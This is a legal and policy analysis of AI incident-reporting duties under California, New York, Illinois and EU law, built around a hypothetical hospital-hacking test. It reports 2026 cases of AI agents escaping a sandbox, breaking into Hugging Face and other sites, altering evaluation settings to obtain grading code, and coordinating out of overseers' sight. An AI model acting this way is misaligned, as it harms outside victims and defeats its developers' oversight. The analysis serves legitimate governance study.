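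The bill requires developers to keep these records but not to file them, so an authority would not learn through it what the hospital test had found. A developer that reported the finding anyway would gain little protection, because complying with regulations does not by itself defeat a claim under the bill.

Ramakrishnan sees broader limits in product liability law, including its poor fit with internal deployment and its focus on consumers' interests. The potential victims in the hospital case are not consumers of the model. Ramakrishnan also considers vicarious liability, which would make a developer responsible for its model's actions roughly as an employer is responsible for an employee's. Ramakrishnan finds problems with the scope of this approach and with deciding what standard to hold a machine to.

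Ramakrishnan prefers to improve negligence law. Courts would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt a malfunction doctrine. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, such as breaking into a computer system, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Developers ought then to benefit less from having no records, since the model's behaviour would itself be evidence.

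The reform seems sensible, but someone would still have to be injured before the doctrine applied. Ramakrishnan does not claim otherwise, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check in advance that developers are investigating the risks properly.

### Duties to warn and promises of safety

Under liability law, a manufacturer must warn users about serious risks that it knows or should know about, and in many US states this can include risks discovered after a sale. The Future of Life Institute's product bill lists distributors, deployers and end users as those to be warned. That leaves out a hospital that runs the vulnerable program but has never used the AI model, and an unreleased model has no outside users to warn.

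The law sometimes requires people to protect strangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that such a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend the duty to a case without an identifiable victim. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The developer in the hospital case resembles the county more than the therapist, because it knows what kind of harm might occur but not who will suffer it. In both cases, the parents sued after their child had died.

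Consumer-protection law can apply earlier, because US federal and state laws prohibit deceptive business practices and a public authority can often sue over a false statement without identifying anyone it injured. Several authorities used these laws in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October over claims that ChatGPT was safe. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot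 Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Consumer-protection laws punish a developer for saying that its model cannot do something when its own tests show that it can. They are less useful against a developer that says nothing. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, especially when it makes another statement misleading, but a company can lower its legal risk by making fewer and vaguer claims about safety. Consumer-protection laws therefore work best alongside a law that requires disclosure.

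### The European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. But courts could have ordered disclosure only if the system was suspected of having already caused damage, so the directive would not have produced a warning before harm.

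The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An individual can claim compensation without proving fault if a defective product causes death, injury, property damage or the loss of personal data. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

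A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Because the defence depends on what knowledge existed rather than what the manufacturer knew, a developer can't strengthen it by skipping a test that others knew how to run. But a claimant still needs an injury and a defect, and an ability to find security flaws in other companies' software is not obviously a defect.

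### Asking a court to act first

An injunction is the only civil remedy that courts can clearly grant before harm occurs. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 seek injunctions against AI developers.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's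 spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major laboratory has experienced.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting a separate violation for every person who relied on a misleading statement would produce a far larger sum.

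The dispute over information may matter more than the money. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This dispute followed a widely publicized break-in, and an official who had not heard of any incident would have had much less idea what to ask for.

Four days earlier, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had sued to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best each has now. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human direction. They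 are asking for an order before the catastrophe they fear occurs, though Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with attacks and escapes that have already happened.

The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, allowing unauthorised access to computers and violating the state's policy of promoting safe AI development. They cite a California law that bars developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defence.

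Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The advocacy groups suing AI companies say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. An advocacy group's staff time can therefore count as the required loss, even if no one has been injured.

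Persuading a judge to grant the order will be harder. The judge would have to decide that the future danger is real enough to justify halting the work of five large developers, and define when one model is "more capable" than another. No ruling had been reported in either case by early December, and the allegations in both remain unproven.

The nonprofits also cite the companies' public warnings as grounds for stopping them. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. That is a fair use of the evidence, but other executives may conclude that they should have been less candid.

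Both lawsuits also depend on dangers that outsiders already know about. A hospital could not ask for an injunction against a model it had never heard of. Florida's pending motion against OpenAI comes closer to addressing this problem, because outside oversight of new models could let someone beyond the company see a dangerous capability before an accident. But such an order would bind only OpenAI, and it would depend on one judge in one state.

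## What must developers report under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers, and each requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since the start of 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

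New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's law, so all three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. Under that definition, a developer does not have to file an incident report merely because its model showed a dangerous ability in a test. The laws do require developers to disclose some information before harm occurs, but in general safety documents whose contents depend largely on what the developer chose to examine.

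### Which companies must report

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so its duties can begin long before release. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

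Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and few customers would therefore have to report an incident but face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

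New York's law is slightly narrower than California's. It exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

A computation threshold is easy to check but may go out of date. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a model as dangerous as today's with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt any changes.

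### Four kinds of incident

Under all three laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
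- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury. By then the thieves might have had the model for months, and the developer might be unable to connect the injury to the theft.

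The catastrophe and deception categories both depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

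The words about human oversight are a poor fit for crimes in which a person uses AI as a tool. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it shuts down several hospitals' computer networks, and 60 patients die. The gang oversaw the attack and the model obeyed its user throughout, so the deaths arguably did not result from a catastrophic risk as the laws define it, and the developer might not have to file an incident report. A court could still find that the gang's oversight was too slight to be meaningful, especially if the model did most of the work alone.

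### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The laws differ more in procedures than in definitions, as the table shows. New York's rules come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
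| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First annual summary of incidents, without company names | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule can require a warning before harm occurs, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that discovers another kind of imminent danger has no duty to report it under this rule.

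The report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and describe it in a "short and plain statement". The state's reporting form must also include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. None of the laws requires the developer to include test results, describe the model's abilities or explain which safeguards failed. California's agency accepts reports through a confidential portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

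California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company just big enough to count as a large frontier developer. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act set those limits at $10 million and $30 million. Fines of this size may be enough to stop a company from forgetting to file a form, but they are unlikely to persuade a company to report if it expects the report to cost it far more than $3 million in lawsuits or lost business.

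### The Hugging Face break-in

The most informative test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes what the public knew that month. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

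OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and put the agents in a sandbox without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, all apparently without being told to.

METR's later report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers.

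Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the result would have been the same under all three. The incident caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury. The remaining category is deception, which they divide into three elements.

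The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. Or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Some later evidence strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. That sounds much like subverting a developer's controls, though a lawyer could still dispute whether it was deceptive.

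The deception must also occur outside a test designed to bring it out. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and did not expect an attack on a real company.

They consider the remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk of catastrophe a little, and a break-in with no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This view may be too favorable to the developer. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and OpenAI's agents did both. A regulator could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents doing so together demonstrated an increased risk, even though the damage was small. But the laws do not define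 how large an increase must be to count as "material", and the developer first decides whether its own incident qualifies.

Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is persuasive whichever reading is right. An authority needs a report partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous it is. Under these laws, the developer has no duty to report until it has settled both questions. Much of what the public now knows about the agents' behaviour came from an outside investigation.

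The public learned of this incident because it had an outside victim and both companies chose to describe it. OpenAI has disclosed more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, but the loss-of-control category would require a report only for those in which somebody was hurt. No deadline begins while an incident goes unnoticed, and some agents had been working to hack other companies undetected for months, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

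New York legislators had considered a definition that would have worked better here. An early version of the RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate, required developers to report any "safety incident" that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. These incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft of model weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified, and so would the theft of a powerful model. The legislature later replaced this definition with California's.

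### The hospital test

In the hospital case, the developer has no critical safety incident to report in any of the three states. When the unreleased model breaks into hospital software on the test machine, nobody has stolen the weights, the model has stayed under control, and no harm has occurred. The model also did not deceive the testers, because it did what they asked.

New York's earlier definition would not have covered this result either. The result might be good evidence of increased risk, but the model acted on request and every control worked. A law that requires an incident can therefore leave a dangerous capability unreported, even if it does not require harm.

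Even if the model had escaped from the test machine and entered a real hospital's network, the developer would have no clear duty to report. The duty would become clear if the intrusion disrupted treatment and injured a patient, because one injury is enough for the loss-of-control category. In California, the developer would then have 15 days to report it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for managing safety risks when they report a danger, even if no incident has occurred. The staff must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A safety engineer could therefore have legal protection for telling the attorney general about a danger that the company has no duty to report as an incident.

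### What developers must disclose before harm

The laws also require frontier developers to publish or file several documents even when no incident has occurred. These documents could reveal a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt, and are probably the most useful part of the laws for that purpose.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. In Illinois, this duty and a requirement for an annual independent audit begin in 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer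 must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, so offering it only to selected customers still requires a report. Giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The deadline would have prevented a delay like the one with GPT-4o's system card if that model had met the laws' definition of a frontier model.

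Developers can leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

For an unreleased model, the most relevant document is a confidential summary. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar requirements, but developers there need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

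A quarterly summary can arrive too late to give warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after giving its staff access. If a developer on that schedule sent a summary just before giving its staff access, the next one would not be due until weeks after the announcement.

The summary also covers only risks from the developer's own use of the model. In the hospital case, the developer might include the finding because the model could attack real hospitals if it escaped. But if the developer was mainly worried about criminals using the model after release, it could reasonably treat the finding as part of a different assessment. The state might then not learn of the finding until the transparency report, and the developer could redact the details from that.

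The more serious limit is that the laws do not prescribe which assessments of internal risk a developer must make or how thorough they must be. They require it only to summarise any it has made. If its testers never tried hospital software, or gave up too soon, the summary could be accurate and still give false reassurance.

The duty to follow a published framework helps somewhat. In California, a developer breaks the law if it promises to test every model's hacking ability before wide internal use and then does not. But the developer writes the framework itself and can make the next version vaguer as long as it publishes a justification. Arnold and Llerena point out that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them gives companies an incentive to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026)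 would address part of this problem by having the state's new AI office set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks.

### Should the states ask for more?

Arnold and Llerena want legislators to lower the threshold for basic reports. They argue that developers should at least have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. But they don't want the law to rely only on terms like "loss of control" and "deception", because these are difficult to prove and arguably do not describe the Hugging Face incident. They would require developers to report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected events, security failures, and signs of advanced capability in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

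That would probably include the hospital test, which would be a considerable change. It could also include much else, since almost every new frontier model is better than the last at something dangerous. Arnold and Llerena propose making most reports easy to file. Developers could report many events periodically, combine and anonymise some of them, and send a simple notice during an emergency, with details to follow. The law would require more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories of events. Agencies could adjust the rules as they learned which events mattered, and investigate when a report left important questions unanswered.

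New York already has some of this flexibility. PolicyRisk reports that the state's new office will be able to make rules and add requirements, such as follow-up reports after an incident. It is less clear how far the office could go towards requiring reports of capabilities, because the legislature has defined incidents narrowly.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend possible changes to the law. One was to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a critical safety incident, so that it covered the recently reported ones. Newsom also asked about placing independent evaluators inside the largest developers, having outsiders verify their safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop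 new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that he had vetoed a 2024 bill that included outside audits and a kill switch. SB 53 was the compromise that followed.

There is a reasonable case for that compromise. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The report treats the law as a first step and accepts that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

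This is a good argument for starting with disclosure rather than detailed technical rules, but a weaker one for keeping the current definition of an incident. If SB 53 is mainly meant to give the state evidence about AI risks, it should be clear whether a developer had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

California's Government Operations Agency has recommended measures that go much further than SB 53. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes wider incident reporting and would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor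 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In an emergency, officials could order a developer to shut a model down.

The faster deadline would make no difference in the hospital case, because there is no incident to report within 48 hours or 15 days. Adding loss-of-control incidents would not help either, but independent testing might. Under the proposal, licensed evaluators would test models against state standards and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An evaluator that saw the model break into hospital software could tell the state even if the developer did not want to. Whether anyone ran that test would depend on what the standards required.

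None of these recommendations is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them after taking office in January, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin thinks a court challenge threatens the plan more than a vote in Congress to override state AI laws.

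## What must developers report under the EU AI Act and Chinese rules?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models for serious risks, which the California, New York and Illinois laws do not. It also requires them to report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

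Some EU duties begin while a model is in training. Developers that have signed a voluntary code of practice also describe a model's dangerous capabilities to the European Commission, the EU's executive, around the time of release. The duty to report a serious incident begins only after harm has occurred. Lawyers disagree about whether any of these duties apply to a model that its developer never puts on the EU market.

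### Notice that a large model is coming

The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission can also designate models below the Act's threshold as having systemic risk.

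Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers plan their computing needs well in advance. A developer could therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has a finished model to test.

But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and a figure for computation may be enough. The developer may also argue with the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It therefore has more reason to volunteer evidence of the model's limits than of its dangerous capabilities. In the hospital case, the Commission would know that a large model existed but not whether it could break into hospital software.

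### A duty to test

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods. Developers must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use.

This partly solves the problem of developers that don't look for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that tests poorly may be breaking the law. The Commission would have to show what the state of the art required, which is easier when competitors have published their methods. For example, Anthropic's account of testing Mythos Preview on real operating systems and browsers makes it harder for another developer to argue that standard hacking exercises were enough.

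Article 55 does not require developers to send their test results to anyone. The Commission can request the results, but it would first have to know that a model warranted a request.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but can show compliance in another way.

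Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must cover at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must include:

- a general description of the model's capabilities and tendencies, and how they differ from those of the developer's other models
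- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the testers elicited the model's abilities and scored them
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular runs that matter for understanding a risk
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

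This is the most useful document for the hospital case that any of the laws discussed so far require. The developer would have to include the successful break-in because it is an evaluation result relevant to cyberattacks. The details about elicitation would also let an official see when a reassuring result came from a ten-minute test. Random examples make it harder for the developer to show only the model's safest answers.

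The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days after the release, provided it has sent an interim one. Customers could therefore use the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the detailed test results. If the developer later learns something that seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, it must update the report.

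Each signatory to the Code also writes a safety framework, in which it defines levels of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The AI Office receives this framework too, so a developer might warn officials about a dangerous capability before it exists. The forecast may be wrong, but it gives officials a reason to ask questions before release.

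### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 also requires developers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The definition in European Commission's *Article 3* covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

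- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list covers more kinds of harm than the US definition of a critical safety incident, but developers must report only after one of those harms has occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a separate reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems, as a way to create an early warning system. Such a warning can help prevent later harm, but it comes only after the first harm has occurred.

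The definition also fits models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is a component that thousands of products may share, and its developer may never hear about harm caused by a customer's product. Some of the worst things that can happen to a model also involve no product. If spies copied its weights, for example, no AI system would have malfunctioned, and the theft itself might cause none of the listed harms.

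The word "irreversible" creates another difficulty. Suppose a model shuts down a hospital's network for two days before staff restore it from backups. The disruption was serious, but the developer could argue that it was reversible and so did not have to be reported. The developer would clearly have to report it if a patient died or suffered serious harm as a result.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event, and argues that it should cover harm that builds up through interactions between systems. The guidance is for high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition of a serious incident. The events of 2026 make the objection look well founded. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, no single agent's behaviour would have explained the attack.

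The Commission has tried to fill part of the gap. Its guidelines for general-purpose models state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out. Measure 9.3 of the Code also includes such breaches, among them theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. It sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

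| What the incident led to | In the Act's definition? | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | Not by name | 5 days |
| A death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

Signatories must also report when they suspect it is reasonably likely that their model caused one of these outcomes, so an unfinished investigation is no excuse for waiting. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

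If the model in the hospital case escaped and broke into a real hospital's network, a signatory would have five days to report a serious breach, even if no patient was hurt. But the Code binds only companies that choose to sign it, and violating it does not automatically violate the Act. A court could decide that the Commission had added a category that the legislature left out. The original hospital test would not count under either definition, because the developer attacked its own copy of the program.

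### What OpenAI chose to report

OpenAI has signed the Code, and its conduct in 2026 shows how much the current rules leave to the developer's judgement. It reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not an earlier one at RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

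On 11 May, RubyGems began receiving a new account every two or three minutes and a flood of junk files. It closed registrations the next day and kept them closed for four days. Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026) reports that security companies spent months treating the episode as an attack by an unknown hacker. In September, a nonprofit research group called the Nightingale Collective traced it to OpenAI's agents, partly because the agents had put "OAI" in file names.

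The agents had been filling in spreadsheets and writing reports during a training run without full internet access, and they used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. According to the researchers, they also tried to exploit two flaws in the site, one of which RubyGems didn't know about. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm these attempts.

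Nobody was hurt, and closing registrations for four days is probably not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Act did not require a report. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches makes the answer less clear, especially if the researchers are right about the two flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. Alternatively, OpenAI may not have known what its agents had done until outsiders told it, in which case the better question is why its monitoring missed their actions.

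Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident. Between May and July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used an abandoned German wiki as a noticeboard, and researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 of them. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report, apparently about the wiki. Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson may have meant the Hugging Face report.

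On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI sent the warning to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

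OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. If the incident qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have expired on 16 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told Australia. The Act's definition doesn't require the harm to occur in the EU, although its fundamental rights category refers to obligations under EU law. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until it finished its own investigation.

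### Models that never reach the EU market

RubyGems and the hospital case both involve models that were still in development, which the Act may not cover at all. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which means first making it available there in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* treats such models as outside the Act altogether. On that interpretation, the developer in the hospital case would have no EU duty to test or report on its model.

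Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it also applies before release. Article 52 requires a developer to give notice when it learns that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before or during training. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its release. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run.

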